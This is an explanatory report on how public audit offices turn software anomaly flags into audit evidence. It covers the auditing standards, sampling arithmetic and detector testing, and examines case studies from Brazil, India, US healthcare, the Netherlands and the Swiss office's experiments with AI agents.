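Protte and Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. algorithmic auditors*, tested this with 170 students at a German university. Each student privately drew a numbered card from an urn and reported the number. One participant in each session then won €15 times the number they had reported, so lying could increase their winnings. Nearly all the cards were 2s, so the researchers could identify individual lies.

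Either a person or a computer program checked the winner's report. Only some participants knew the rules of the check, which were always the same. Higher reports were more likely to be checked, and bigger lies were more likely to be penalized.

| Who checked | Were the rules disclosed? | Honest | Lied by less than the maximum | Claimed a 6 falsely | Average report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Yes | 52.1% | 35.4% | 12.5% | 3.06 |
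| Machine | Yes | 51.2% | 39.0% | 9.7% | 3.17 |
| Person | No | 60.5% | 18.6% | 20.9% | 3.21 |
| Machine | No | 42.1% | 10.5% | 47.4% | 4.16 |

The size of the lies differed significantly between the four groups, but the share of participants who lied at all did not. When a machine applied secret rules, almost half the participants claimed the maximum, compared with about one in ten when they knew the machine's rules. When the rules were disclosed, it made no significant difference whether a person or a machine did the checking.

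Protte and Djawadi point out that people who know the rules can work out their chances. For someone whose true number was 2, falsely reporting a 5 carried a 30% risk of a penalty and an average prize of €57. Reporting a 6 raised the risk to 40% but the average prize to only €60, so a cautious person might well stop at 5 or lower. Someone who didn't know the rules could not know that a small lie was safer than a big one, and might as well claim the maximum.

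The experiment differs from an audit of a roads agency in several ways. The students made only one decision, and even a winner who was caught lying received money. Officials face repeated audits and can lose their jobs. They also have time to learn what a detector flags, which the students could not do from a single draw. The groups were also small, with only 38 people facing the secret machine. The experiment gives reason to doubt that secrecy always deters dishonesty, but it does not justify publishing every threshold.

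The experiment compared only telling auditees everything with telling them nothing, but an office could also disclose part of its method. It could announce that software scores every payment, that larger irregularities are more likely to lead to an inquiry, and what the penalties are, while keeping the exact rules secret. It could also announce that it checks some payments at random, which would reveal little of use to an official, who can't arrange a payment to avoid a random draw.

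None of these arguments for secrecy applies to the auditors. A vendor may say it withholds its thresholds to stop people from gaming the tool, but it can still guard against that while sharing them with the audit office in confidence.

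## How a flag becomes audit evidence

An explanation can show an auditor why a €9,400 payment for road salt got a high score, but she can't report the score as proof that the payment was wrong. The detector calculated the score from the agency's own ledger, so it adds no new fact about what the agency bought. If the payroll clerk typed "road salt" for something else, the detector scored the false description. Simple rules have the same limit. In their test of rules combined with learned scores, Gronewald and colleagues point out that an entry on a list of weekend postings is not automatically fraudulent or even anomalous.

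A second flag on a payment adds much evidence only if it reacts to something different from the first. At auditee B, one flag raises the odds that an entry is wrong from 1:499 to about 1:42. A second, independent flag from an equally strong detector would raise them to about 1:3.5. If both detectors react to the same Saturday date, the second flag adds almost nothing.

### Checking one payment

The auditor can start by writing down what would make the salt payment wrong, because each possible fault needs different evidence.

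| Possible fault | Evidence that would settle it | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|
| No salt arrived | Date and weight of the delivery | The depot's weighbridge record, or the supplier |
| The clerk had no authority to buy it | List of staff who may approve purchases | The agency's head office |
| The agency paid too much | Contract price per tonne | The procurement file |
| The payment was for something else | Original invoice | The supplier |

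Without such a list, she could accept a tidy document that doesn't answer her question. For example, an invoice shows that a supplier asked for money, but it doesn't show that the salt arrived.

The auditor then needs a document from a source other than the flagged data. A scanned invoice attached to the ledger entry may be enough to expose a typing error. But it is weak evidence against a clerk who invented the purchase, since the clerk could also have made the invoice. Under ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, auditors generally treat evidence as more reliable when it comes from an independent source outside the auditee or when they obtain it directly. The auditor could read the weighbridge record at the depot, or ask the supplier to confirm the delivery directly to the audit office.

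Confirmations can be false too. *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), the newest fraud standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), lists warning signs such as a reply from an email address that the auditor doesn't recognize.

The agency must also have a chance to explain. Auditors ordinarily raise suspected fraud with managers at least one level above the people who seem to be involved, so the payroll clerk should not be the only person she asks. She might ask the depot foreman and the finance manager separately who received the salt. If their answers conflict, ISA 240 requires her to find out why. If they agree that the clerk was covering for a colleague, she still needs the staff rota to support their explanation.

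The auditor can now conclude that the payment is sound, that it is an error, that she suspects fraud, or that she can't tell. Fraud, unlike error, is intentional, and under the ISAs an auditor doesn't legally determine whether it has occurred. The last outcome is the easiest to record wrongly. If the depot can't find the weighbridge ticket, the payment is unresolved, but an auditor facing a deadline may be tempted to call it sound.

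The sum is small, but *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, from Australia's standards board (AUASB), advises that even an otherwise insignificant fraud is ordinarily material by nature if a senior manager or public official committed it.

### How far an error extends

If no salt arrived, the auditor's concern extends beyond that one payment. The IAASB warns that an instance of fraud is unlikely to be isolated, and auditors who find one must reconsider how far they can rely on what managers have told them and on the evidence they already have. The auditor could list everything the payroll clerk posted outside payroll during the year. If that came to 37 payments, she could check them all.

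The best way to find similar errors is to search for a known pattern. Once the team knows about the split gravel order, it can search the purchasing system for order numbers with several invoices that together exceed €50,000. This search covers unflagged payments as well as flagged ones. But it is another fixed rule, and the team could write it only after someone had found the first case by reading a file.

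When there is no pattern to search for, the team has to estimate the number of wrong entries from a sample. Suppose 1,100 of the roads agency's 1,900 flags came from the weekend rule, and the auditors examine a random 40 of them and find two wrong entries. The best estimate is 5%, or 55 wrong entries among the 1,100. The plausible range is about 7 to 186, so the team would need to do more work before putting a figure in a report. The estimate also covers only weekend flags. If a team had instead read the 60 entries with the highest learned scores, it couldn't extend its results to the rest, because it chose those entries for being unlike the others.

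### Recording why a flag was dismissed

A later reader learns almost nothing from "Reviewed, no issue". A useful note on the salt payment might read: "Depot weighbridge record shows delivery on 12 July. Supplier confirmed quantity and price. July rota shows payroll clerk covering for accounts clerk. Price matches contract." Another auditor could repeat those checks and see that nobody had looked at who approved the purchase.

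The file should keep flags that auditors checked separate from flags that nobody opened. The roads agency's team examines 60 of 1,900 flags. If the software closes the other 1,840 as "no issue" at the end of the audit, the record will show 1,840 decisions that nobody made. If the office then uses these records to retrain the detector, it would be trained to treat the unexamined entries as normal.

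One explanation can sometimes cover many flags. If a payment system runs a batch every Saturday, the auditor can explain 300 weekend dates in a single note. She still needs to show that the batch exists and that the 300 entries came from it. She also needs to show that she tested some of the entries for other faults, because the batch explains the date of a payment but not whether the agency owed the money.

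### What auditors must do under the standards

National audit offices work under standards that closely follow those for private firms. INTOSAI has adopted the ISAs for financial audits and numbers them in the 2000s, so ISA 240 becomes ISSAI 2240. Compliance audits fall under ISSAI 4000 and performance audits under ISSAI 3000. If the agency recorded both halves of the gravel order correctly, the breach of tender law is mainly a matter for ISSAI 4000.

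| Standard | INTOSAI number | What it means for an auditor with a list of flags |
|---|---|---|
| ISA 220, quality management | ISSAI 2220 | Watch for automation bias within the team |
| ISA 240, fraud | ISSAI 2240 | Test journal entries in every financial audit |
| ISA 330, responses to risk | ISSAI 2330 | Get more persuasive evidence where the risk is higher |
| ISA 500, evidence | ISSAI 2500 | Judge whether information is relevant and reliable before using it |

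Because managers can override controls, the IAASB requires auditors to test journal entries however low they judge that risk to be. Auditors must ask finance staff about unusual entries, obtain evidence that the set of entries is complete, select entries made at the end of the period, and decide whether to test the rest of the year. They may need supporting documents that show the business reason for each entry they select.

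Software is optional in this work. The revised standard lists anomaly detection on a whole population, used to identify items for further investigation, as one example of how to make an audit less predictable. Unpredictability helps because staff who know the usual tests can more easily hide things from them.

The requirement for a complete set of entries is hard to meet because managers can make "top-side" adjustments directly to the financial statements. If the roads agency's finance director moves €3 million between headings in the spreadsheet that produces the annual accounts, the ledger may not record the change. A detector that reads only the ledger then can't flag it, even if the export passes every reliability check.

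Fraud may also take a different form in public accounts than in company accounts. Private companies often have reasons to overstate revenue, and auditors normally presume a risk of fraud in it. The IAASB notes that public bodies may have less incentive to misstate revenue, but that their spending can carry a fraud risk, especially when the law limits it. For example, an agency near its budget limit could post a December invoice in January, and the entry would look ordinary on its own.

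The revised ISA 240 takes effect for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so for most bodies that report by calendar year it will first apply to the audit of the 2027 accounts. IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025) encourages countries to consider adopting it early.

ISA 330 requires auditors to design procedures that respond to the risks they have assessed. This is a problem for an office that relies on one ranked list. Gronewald and colleagues argue that if nearly all the hits are of one type, the other risks remain untested, even if the precision is high. They also caution that a type of anomaly isn't in itself an audit risk. A posting to a never-used account matters to the audit only if the team can say what might be wrong with it.

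In August, IAASB (2026) opened a consultation on revisions to ISA 330, ISA 500 and ISA 520, the standard on analytical procedures. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* include a new definition of audit evidence for a digital environment. The board is taking comments until 15 December (IAASB, *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*) and plans to finalise the standards in the last quarter of 2027 (IAASB, *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027*, 2026). The existing versions apply until the new ones take effect.

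Guidance in ISA 220 warns auditors about automation bias, and the AUASB reminds them that automated tools don't replace skepticism and judgment. Such reminders are unlikely to have much effect on their own, because warnings have had mixed results outside auditing.

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) adopted amendments on technology-assisted analysis in 2024, for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. When an auditor uses criteria to select items to investigate in a substantive test (a test for misstatements in the accounts), she has to consider whether those items point to a misstatement, a weak control or a risk she had missed. If she uses one analysis for two purposes, it has to meet the aims of both. These rules cover audits of listed companies and of brokers and dealers. Government audits follow GAO's Government Auditing Standards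 instead, so public-sector auditors aren't bound by the PCAOB's rules but could use them as a model.

### When auditors may leave flags unexamined

IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Support Material Related to Technology* (2023), a question-and-answer document that explains the standards without adding to them, gives the clearest guidance on long lists of flags. Auditors may follow up a representative sample of flagged items if they have a reasonable basis for drawing conclusions about all of them. If the flags are varied, auditors can group similar ones, for example by amount or date, and sample each group. Otherwise they can examine every flag, or set the list aside and test the original payments in another way.

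Before any of this, the team should compare the list with what it expected. If it expected about 300 flags at the roads agency and got 1,900, the cause may be a badly chosen setting or a misunderstanding of how the agency works. After a change of system in the middle of the year, the team might test the affected months separately. It may also adjust the detector, but the IAASB rules out three reasons for doing so:

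- to cut the amount of work
- to get the same number of flags as last year
- to reduce flags caused by data that the team knows to be poor

A team without enough time to investigate its results should change the audit plan.

That is a problem for a team that has time to review only 60 flags. Working down a ranked list until the hours run out has much the same effect as raising the threshold to cut the work. The practice can still be acceptable, depending on the purpose of the test. If the team is still assessing risks, it wants to learn something general, such as that one depot's payments look odd, and it needn't investigate every flag. If it is relying on the flags as its test of the payments, reviewing the 60 highest-scoring ones is not enough. It has to resolve all 1,900, sample them properly or find other evidence about the payments. The team should decide which of these purposes applies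 before it runs the detector, because afterwards it will know which answer means less work.

Scoring every payment doesn't remove the need for a safety margin either. Auditors plan their tests around performance materiality, an amount set below the level at which errors would matter, so that small errors they miss don't add up to a large one. The IAASB keeps this requirement even when software processes a whole population. The tool may miss some kinds of misstatement, and a test of recorded payments can't show that the agency recorded every payment.

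### A worked example from the UK regulator

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates company auditors in the UK, published its first guidance on AI in audit in June 2025. The guidance, *AI in audit* (2025), gives an invented example in which an audit firm builds a tool to find potentially fraudulent journal entries at a retailer. The firm combines a learned model with fixed rules, because a model that looks for unusual entries may miss those that a company consistently posts to the wrong accounts. The firm then decides how much weight to give the model and each rule in rating an entry "high risk", so an entry that fails only one rule may not get that rating.

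In the example, the tool gives some entries a high score because their amounts are uncommon for entries with that description posted at that time. The auditors check the amounts and find them correct. They then ask why correct amounts looked unusual, instead of closing the flags as false positives, and realize that the unflagged entries with the same description may be the odd ones. They check those too and find that someone had recorded the descriptions wrongly, although the transactions were genuine. Finally, they record why they believe the fault is confined to these entries.

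The same reasoning would help a public auditor with the ONGC asset records. Only a few of these records are complete, and false positives on them would point the auditor to the blanks in the rest.

The firm also requires its teams to understand why the model flagged an entry as unusual. The FRC accepts approximate explanations of how the inputs affected the result, and doesn't expect anyone to follow the inner workings of a neural network. How much explanation is enough depends on how the auditors use the tool.

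The guidance divides the paperwork between the audit file and a central record:

| On the audit file | In the central record |
|---|---|
| What the tool does and why the team used it | How the firm developed or chose it |
| Version, settings and input data | When the firm approved and retired each version |
| How the team knew the data were complete and accurate | Tests that show the tool works as intended |
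| How the team used the results | Training for users, including how to limit automation bias |

If a vendor won't supply some of this, the firm may rely on independent assurance that the tool works. The FRC presents all of it as non-prescriptive and warns that too much documentation takes time from more useful work. Its example is also a convenient one, since there was no fraud and the team had time to follow up its doubts.

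The FRC added guidance on generative and agentic AI in March 2026, according to its *AI in Audit* page. The examples in that guidance concern summarising board minutes and reviewing contracts. *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*, from ACCA, a professional body for accountants, stresses that firms and the individuals in charge remain accountable for audit quality.

### Sampling what the detector left alone

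The auditor also needs evidence about the entries without flags. According to the IAASB, the tool's result doesn't require her to investigate them, but her conclusion has to cover the whole population. She can get this evidence from tests done elsewhere in the audit or plan separate ones.

A random sample seems the natural choice. Auditee A has 98,842 unflagged entries, 40 of them wrong, though the auditor doesn't know that. She examines 300 and finds no errors. If a share p of the entries were wrong, the chance of a clean sample would be:

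$(1-p)^{300}$

Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 1%. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the sample size. So with 95% confidence, no more than about 1% of the unflagged entries are wrong, which still allows about 988 errors.

The clean result was also very likely from the start. With 40 wrong entries, a sample of 300 contains none of them 89% of the time, and with 500 it contains none about 22% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 40, the auditor would have to examine about 7,100 entries. A clean random sample helps rule out widespread error, such as a system that miscalculates one payment in twenty, but it provides very little evidence about rare fraud.

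Auditors are more likely to catch large wrong entries if they weight the sample by money. Suppose A's unflagged entries add up to €400 million. The software divides this total into 300 stretches of about €1.33 million, picks one euro at random from each, and gives the auditor the entries that contain those euros. A payment of €200,000 then has a 15% chance of selection, compared with 0.3% in the plain random sample. If five of the 40 wrong entries were payments of that size, the money-weighted sample would include at least one of them about 56% of the time, and the random sample less than 2% of the time.

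A clean result is also easier to interpret, because it puts a limit in euros on the errors. If no error exceeds the recorded amount of its entry, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that overstatements total no more than about €4 million. She can compare that figure with her materiality threshold, whereas 988 wrong entries could be worth almost anything.

The method is poor at finding amounts that are too low. If a clerk records a €90,000 invoice as €9,000, the entry is a tenth as likely to be selected as it should be, and an unrecorded invoice can't be selected at all. To find those errors, the auditor has to trace invoices to the ledger.

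Weighting by risk helps when the office has a good idea of where the wrong entries are. At A there might be 1,200 unflagged payments between €40,000 and €50,000, just under the tender limit, and 10 of the 40 wrong entries might be among them. A random sample of 150 of these payments would include at least one wrong entry about 74% of the time, compared with about 6% for 150 drawn from all unflagged entries. The auditor would still have to look for the other half of each split order.

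This result depends on the auditors' judgment of the risk. If the dishonest payments were all below €5,000, the auditors would find none of them in the 150 reviews, so it makes sense to keep a small part of the sample purely random.

### Testing the office's own detector

One year's samples give too few results to show how well a detector works, so an office should test it separately. The FRC reviewed how the UK's six largest audit firms approve new technology (FRC, 2025). Its *Certification of Automated Tools and Techniques* (2025) describes the process from planning, through design or selection and certification, to maintenance and monitoring. An office that tests a tool only once, before buying it, would leave out maintenance and monitoring.

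**Seeded errors**, planted in a copy of a ledger, are the most direct test. The office should choose error types that match the risks in its own audits, such as split orders, payments above a budget limit and duplicate grants, and count the results for each type. It also matters how many of each type are planted. If the detector flags five out of five split orders, its true recall for them could still be as low as 55%. If it flags 20 out of 20, the lower limit is about 86%. Preferably, someone other than the detector's builder should plant the errors, since builders tend to think of the errors they designed it to catch.

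**Back-testing** uses real errors from past audits. The office runs the detector on the old ledger as it stood before corrections and counts how many of the known errors it flags. The weakness is that auditors know only about the errors they found, and they may have found many of them with an earlier version of the same tool.

| How auditors found the error | Past errors | Flagged by the detector | Share |
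|---|---|---|---|
| Followed up an earlier flag | 50 | 48 | 96% |
| Tip-off, random sample or reading a file | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| All | 80 | 68 | 85% |

In this invented case, the office would be wrong to claim that its detector catches 85% of errors. The 67% figure is a better guide, though it also leaves out errors that nobody has found. An office should therefore record how auditors found each error when they find it, because this takes a few seconds then and the information is almost impossible to reconstruct later. It must also keep past errors out of the model's training data, or the test will mostly measure how well the model has memorized them.

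**Version records** allow someone to reproduce a list of flags. In the FRC's example, the firm freezes its model before use so it doesn't learn during live audits. If a model keeps learning, or the vendor updates it every month, the same ledger can produce different lists in March and May. Rerunning a neural network can also change the list, so it is safest for the office to save the list itself along with the version, the settings and the input file.

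**Drift checks** look for changes that make old test results unreliable. An office can run a fixed file of seeded errors through the tool after each update. If the detector found 18 of 20 split orders before the update and 9 afterwards, the update made it worse. The fixed file can't reveal changes in the auditees' data, so the office also needs to track the share of entries the detector flags in live audits. If that share rises at auditee A from 1.2% to 3.4% in a year, the agency may have made more errors, or it may only have renumbered its accounts. The office should find out which, since tuning the detector back to 1.2% would be an adjustment the IAASB rules out.

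Precision is a noisier signal. At A, 60 reviewed flags should contain about eight wrong entries, but about 7% of the time they will contain four or fewer by chance alone. An office should therefore combine results over a longer period, because reacting to every bad month would mean repeatedly adjusting a tool that had not changed.

The profession's guidance on this is still new. *International News*, from Singapore's institute of accountants (ISCA), dates the first of four IAASB guides on managing the quality of AI tools to 11 November 2026.

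### The questions auditors ask agencies

Audit offices already know many of the right questions to ask about machine learning models, because they ask government departments about theirs. The UK's National Audit Office and its counterparts in Norway, the Netherlands, Finland and Germany wrote a joint paper and a catalogue of questions for auditing these models. The risks they identified in agencies can easily arise in an audit office too.

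| Risk in an agency | The same risk in an audit office |
|---|---|
| Developers improve one performance figure and neglect compliance, transparency and fairness | The data unit picks the detector with the most hits, though nearly all are of one type |
| The people who own the model don't tell its developers what they need | Audit teams with time for 60 reviews receive 1,900 flags |
| The agency buys a model without knowing how to maintain it | Nobody can tell whether a vendor's update changed the flags |

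Fairness deserves more attention than auditors may expect. A detector that looks for rare values could flag small or new suppliers more often because the agency seldom pays them. Each flag may bring a supplier questions and delays, so the audit office should check whether these flags are right as often as flags on large suppliers. Privacy is also a concern. An office that matches payroll files to find people with two full-time jobs also processes the personal data of thousands who have only one. It should be able to show its legal basis for this, as it would expect any department to do.

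If an agency answered these questions by saying that its own developers were satisfied, an auditor would not accept the answer. The staff who examine agencies' models could also examine the audit office's own detector, as long as they didn't build it. A small office may have nobody who is both qualified and independent of the project, but it could ask another country's audit office to do the review. The five offices that wrote the catalogue have shown that they can work together on these questions.

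## How public auditors use flags in practice

An audit office that tested its tools and kept records in these ways could report what share of its flags proved right. Published accounts of real tools tend to give figures such as money saved or tenders scanned instead, and many come from the institution that runs the tool.

### Brazil's alerts on public tenders

Alice is software that reads Brazilian public tenders, often while they are still open, and alerts auditors to possible problems. Two federal bodies use it: the Comptroller General (CGU), which is the government's internal control body, and the federal audit court (TCU), which is Brazil's national audit office. Souto (2024), a student who reviewed the literature on Alice, credits CGU with developing it and notes that few studies of it exist.

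CGU's version collects documents from the official gazette and several purchasing portals, as Borges, Belga and colleagues describe. It analyses the text of each tender notice and checks the details against 46 databases. The software runs 37 automated tests on about 500 tenders a day. Many of these tests appear to be fixed rules or data matches, so an auditor can probably see what triggered an alert. The more critical alerts go into CGU's audit management system, and staff report the results.

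Between 2019 and 2023, alerts at CGU flagged tenders worth more than R$11.7 billion in total. This figure includes the full value of each flagged tender, not the harm in it. A R$100 million tender with one doubtful clause therefore adds R$100 million, even if an auditor dismisses the alert the same day.

In a master's dissertation, Menezes (2022) examined what happened after Alice flagged irregularities at the audit court from 2017 to 2020. She found that the court had prevented about R$291 million of possibly improper spending. This is better evidence, because the court had to act on the alerts. However, Menezes worked largely from the court's own rulings, annual reports and other official documents. The total also doesn't show how many alerts auditors read to achieve it, or how many of the same problems would have been found through a losing bidder's complaint.

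Dantas and Martins assessed the financial benefits of CGU's Alice and the quality of its alerts, and concluded that the tool identifies irregularities in time and that its benefits exceed its costs. CGU's own journal published the article, so the evaluation may not be independent. A tool can also pay for itself when nearly all its alerts are false positives. If 1,000 alerts cost €200 each to check and one of them stops a €1 million overcharge, the office saves a net €800,000 even though only 0.1% of the alerts were confirmed.

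None of these results is a confirmation rate. The closest figure comes from Alice 360, a newer tool that the audit court piloted with state audit courts to find overpriced purchases of medicines, fuel and IT. Its precision in the pilot was 94.1%, on a limited sample. But the auditors were checking whether the tool had found similar items to compare prices with, not whether the purchases were overpriced. A tool can correctly match two boxes of the same medicine and still raise a false alarm if the price of the more expensive box included delivery to a remote clinic.

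Other offices could copy one feature of Alice 360. The tool returns the items it used for the comparison and can label a result "inconclusive" when it has fewer than three. An auditor who sees that label knows that the missing alert is not evidence for or against a problem.

The audit court also passes some of its findings back to the people responsible for the tool. In a 2023 ruling on its monitoring of IT purchases, TCU reported savings and named overpricing and unfair limits on competition among the main risks. It sent the ruling and supporting report to its innovation unit, which was to consider improvements to Alice. A report like this can suggest a new test, but to adjust an existing one, the unit would also need to know which alerts auditors confirmed and which they dismissed.

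### India's plans to test every transaction

India's audit office already flags repeatedly cancelled tenders and rival bidders that share an IP address. Its report for 2025-26 sets out a much larger programme, with more use of machine learning and analysis of whole populations of transactions, according to Financial Express. The office expects to use data from the central government's payment system, the goods and services tax network, integrated financial management systems, and the system that pays benefits directly to citizens.

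Together these databases could support matches that no single one allows. A supplier might bill a state government for €300,000 of cement while reporting no sales to the tax network. That would be a strong flag if both systems used the same supplier number, but a weak one if the office had to match on names.

These are plans, and Financial Express reports no confirmation rate for the programme. The office says the new methods will make its findings more precise but has yet to show this, and more data will also bring more false positives. The roadmap also includes more standard audit designs and assessment frameworks, which might at least lead different offices to treat the same flag in the same way.

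K. Sanjay Murthy, who heads the Indian office, says this kind of work requires a strong legal right to government data, digital evidence that auditors can trust, and arrangements for combining data across public authorities (Bhardwaj, 2026, *CAG offers AI, data analytics training to global audit institutions*). Digital evidence will be hard to keep trustworthy while systems change. The office plans to replace its own accounting application and move existing ones to the cloud, and a migration can easily change the account codes that detectors depend on.

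A mistaken flag on a benefit payment can harm an individual. A flagged ministry has staff who can answer an auditor's questions, but a pensioner whose payment stops because her name resembles someone else's may not know she was flagged. The office should confirm such matches before anyone acts on them.

### Healthcare fraud audits in the United States

In US healthcare, researchers asked the people being audited what happened after software flagged their claims. Legislation required the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs large public health insurance programmes, to build an analytic tool that identifies high-risk claims. Contractors then audited the providers that had submitted those claims. CMS pays these claims itself, so it lacks the independence of a national audit office.

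Koreff, Baudot and Sutton began *How Auditees Experience Data Analytics Driven Audits* by looking for an example of analytics working well, because reports to Congress had described the programme as very successful. They read government documents, some obtained through freedom of information requests, and interviewed 36 people who worked for audited providers. After the first interviews, they changed the study's aim.

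The interviewees said the audits were not finding fraud. Instead, providers received financial penalties, which were cut substantially after a long appeals process. Some organisations declared bankruptcy because of the audits and later won their appeals on most or all of the claims. In those cases, much of the checking that an auditor would normally do before proposing a penalty happened during the appeal, and providers had to stay in business long enough to benefit from it.

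Interviewees blamed the auditors as much as the software. They said the auditors lacked the expertise or credentials for the work, misapplied judgment, and did not act in the public interest. Koreff and colleagues call such auditors paraprofessionals, meaning novices who use technology to guide them through work they aren't otherwise skilled at. They also cite research in which structured audit tools made novices feel more confident and more expert. Such an auditor may miss a good medical reason for an unusual claim and may feel little need to ask about it.

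The interviews are limited evidence because people who have faced penalties have reasons to criticise the auditors, and providers guilty of fraud are unlikely to admit it. The study also doesn't compare novices with professional auditors using the same tool, so it can't separate the effects of bad flags from those of bad reviewing. The researchers point out that interviewees judged these audits against their experience of financial audits, which may be the wrong standard for fraud work. Their advice to have professionals follow up anomalies is sensible, but the study doesn't test it.

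The programme's own accounts support some of the criticism. The government included both projected and actual savings when it calculated the return on each dollar spent. Koreff and colleagues recalculated the return using only actual savings. The last column uses their figures to show how much of the reported return came from actual savings.

| Year | Reported return per dollar | Return from actual savings only | Actual share of reported return |
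|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $3.30 | $0.51 | 15% |
| 2013 | $5.00 | $0.57 | 11% |
| 2014 | $10.00 | $0.88 | 9% |
| 2015 | $11.50 | $1.08 | 9% |

For three years the programme cost more than it actually saved, and in the fourth it saved slightly more than it cost. Projected savings can be real, because stopping a false claim this year may prevent more next year. But estimating them requires an assumption about how long the false claims would have continued, and a programme's managers have an interest in assuming a long time.

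Koreff and colleagues also cite a 2017 finding by the inspector general that the government never collects 80% of the fines. The value of fines imposed is therefore a poor measure of the money a tool recovers. The uncollected share isn't a false-positive rate, because a provider that deserves its fine may be bankrupt or have already spent the money.

A second article on the programme, *Data analytics (Ab)use in healthcare fraud audits* (Koreff, Weisner and Sutton, 2021), argues that the analytic tools promote abuse of power by auditors and push the whole industry toward the same behaviour. According to the article, this lets the government bring about changes that might be too politically difficult to make openly. For example, if a tool flags providers that bill differently from their peers, a clinic with unusually sick patients has a reason to bill like everyone else or to stop taking those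 patients. Few auditors would see this harm, because the clinic would no longer be flagged.

At the world congress that Du describes, one speaker warned that governments can't release machine learning systems that are "85% correct". The accuracy a detector needs depends on how much its flags are checked before they have consequences. When auditors use flags only to decide where to look, 85% would be excellent, since about 14% of flags at auditee A are right. But if flags led directly to penalties, 85% would mean 150 undeserved penalties in every thousand.

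### Dutch subsidies for measures the law already required

The Netherlands Court of Audit used AI for a different purpose in a performance audit of energy policy, published in early 2026. Dutch companies and non-profits that use more than 50,000 kWh of electricity or 25,000 cubic metres of gas a year must take every energy-saving measure that pays for itself within five years. The auditors examined how far public money was also paying for these compulsory measures. In *Using AI and Data Analysis in a Performance Audit*, Ligthart, Lampers and colleagues (2026) explain that they relied heavily on AI to analyse the data and map the overlap between compulsory and publicly funded measures.

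Suppose a bakery uses 60,000 kWh a year and gets a subsidy for efficient lighting that would pay for itself in three years. The bakery has done nothing wrong by accepting the subsidy. Any problem lies in the policy, which pays firms to do what the law already requires. Auditors therefore don't need to visit the bakery, and they can use the software's classification of thousands of such cases as part of their finding.

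That changes which errors matter. In an audit of payments, an auditor can check each flag before reporting it. In an audit of overlap, most of the classifications may go unchecked, but errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. In a hypothetical example, 600 of 2,000 subsidised measures, or 30%, are compulsory. The software correctly marks 90% of these, which is 540, and wrongly marks 10% of the other 1,400, which is 140. It therefore marks 680 measures, or 34%, as compulsory, and the office would slightly overstate the overlap.

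If only 5% of the measures were compulsory, the same software would mark 90 correctly and 190 wrongly. The office would then report 14%, nearly three times the true share. Auditors can correct for this if they have people classify a random sample by hand and measure how often the software is right. With r for the share of compulsory measures it marks and f for the share of other measures it marks:

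$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{reported share} - f}{r - f} = \frac{0.34 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.30$

For an audit like this one, r and f would be more informative than a confirmation rate. Ligthart and colleagues work for the office that did the audit, so their article is an account by the tool's users. An outside reviewer would want the sample that people classified by hand and the rules they followed when a measure's payback time was uncertain.

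### Swiss experiments with AI agents

In all these cases, people decide which tests the software runs. The Swiss Federal Audit Office has begun to experiment with agentic AI, in which a language model plans a task, chooses tools and carries out several steps itself. In *Building a future digital audit workforce*, Willig and Schreyer (2026), who both work at the Swiss office, describe how an audit office could use it.

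The agent can run existing audit tests, such as a script that extracts journal entries or a detector that scores them. Willig and Schreyer suggest connecting the agent to these tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI systems to call outside tools. Auditors decide which tools are available and on what conditions, and the system can log each use. An office could begin with one simple tool, such as a document search, and allow longer chains of tools only after staff have seen how the agent handles short ones.

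Willig and Schreyer use made-up numbers to illustrate the workflow. In their example, an auditor asks an agent to identify suspicious journal entries from the third quarter of 2025. The agent extracts 15,420 entries, a detector flags 127 of them, and a risk-assessment tool selects 23 for the auditor. Willig and Schreyer expect the auditor to concentrate on the high-risk entries while the agent does the extracting and screening. They describe the office's own experience only as early experiments that point to similar possibilities.

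But an agent can lose incorrect entries during extraction and screening. The next table uses the entry counts from the illustration and assumes that 20 of the quarter's entries are incorrect.

| Step | Entries kept | Wrong entries kept (of 20) | How a reviewer could find the lost ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 15,420 | 19 | Compare the extract with the ledger's control total |
| Anomaly detection | 127 | 15 | Test the detector with seeded errors |
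| Risk assessment | 23 | 12 | Read the 104 entries set aside |

The auditor would find that 12 of her 23 entries were wrong. That rate would lead most people to trust the agent, even though it would have missed eight of the 20 wrong entries. Three of the eight are among the 104 entries set aside at the last step, and she could find them in a day or two of reading. Four are among the 15,293 entries that the detector didn't flag, and a random sample would probably miss them.

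The reviewer also has to check decisions that auditors used to make themselves. If an auditor asks an agent to list suspicious entries from the third quarter, "suspicious" could mean large amounts, odd hours or unusual account pairs, and "third quarter" could refer to posting dates or invoice dates. The agent might choose both meanings without asking. If the auditor runs the same instruction twice and gets two lists of 23 entries with only 17 in common, the agent's choices are affecting who gets investigated.

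Willig and Schreyer call for comprehensive logs and independent review of what agents do. A log helps a reviewer follow the agent's steps, but it has no entry for a test the agent never ran. If the agent didn't search for split orders, the reviewer will notice the omission only if she already expected that search. Before opening the log, she could write down the tests she would have run.

Agents can also keep information from earlier tasks. Suppose last year's auditors found that a Saturday payment run explained most weekend flags. An agent that retains this finding might rank weekend entries low this year, even though the agency has stopped the Saturday run. A reviewer therefore needs to know both what the agent carried over and what data it received. Willig and Schreyer mention that agents can criticise and revise their own work, which may catch some slips, but an agent that misinterpreted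 an instruction could easily repeat the error when it checks itself.

The same article imagines an agent that drafts an audit report from six findings and four recommendations, using a template and a tool for translation and style. A reviewer has to trace each claim in such a draft back to its evidence, because a small change of wording can make a payment that was only unusual read as irregular. In ECA Journal (2026), the magazine of the European Court of Auditors, the editor Gaston Moonen calls reviewing AI output daunting because it contains errors and there is so much of it. If an agent takes an hour to produce what a reviewer needs three days to check, the office will be tempted to check less.

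Willig and Schreyer recommend giving agents access only to the tools and data they need, and warn that many public-sector systems were not designed for automated analysis. They also hope that audit offices will share tools, so that one team can adapt another's test without deep technical expertise. Sharing could save small offices a lot of work, but it would also leave more auditors using tests they did not write. In the Dutch experiment, auditors who inherited charts were less willing to do further testing.

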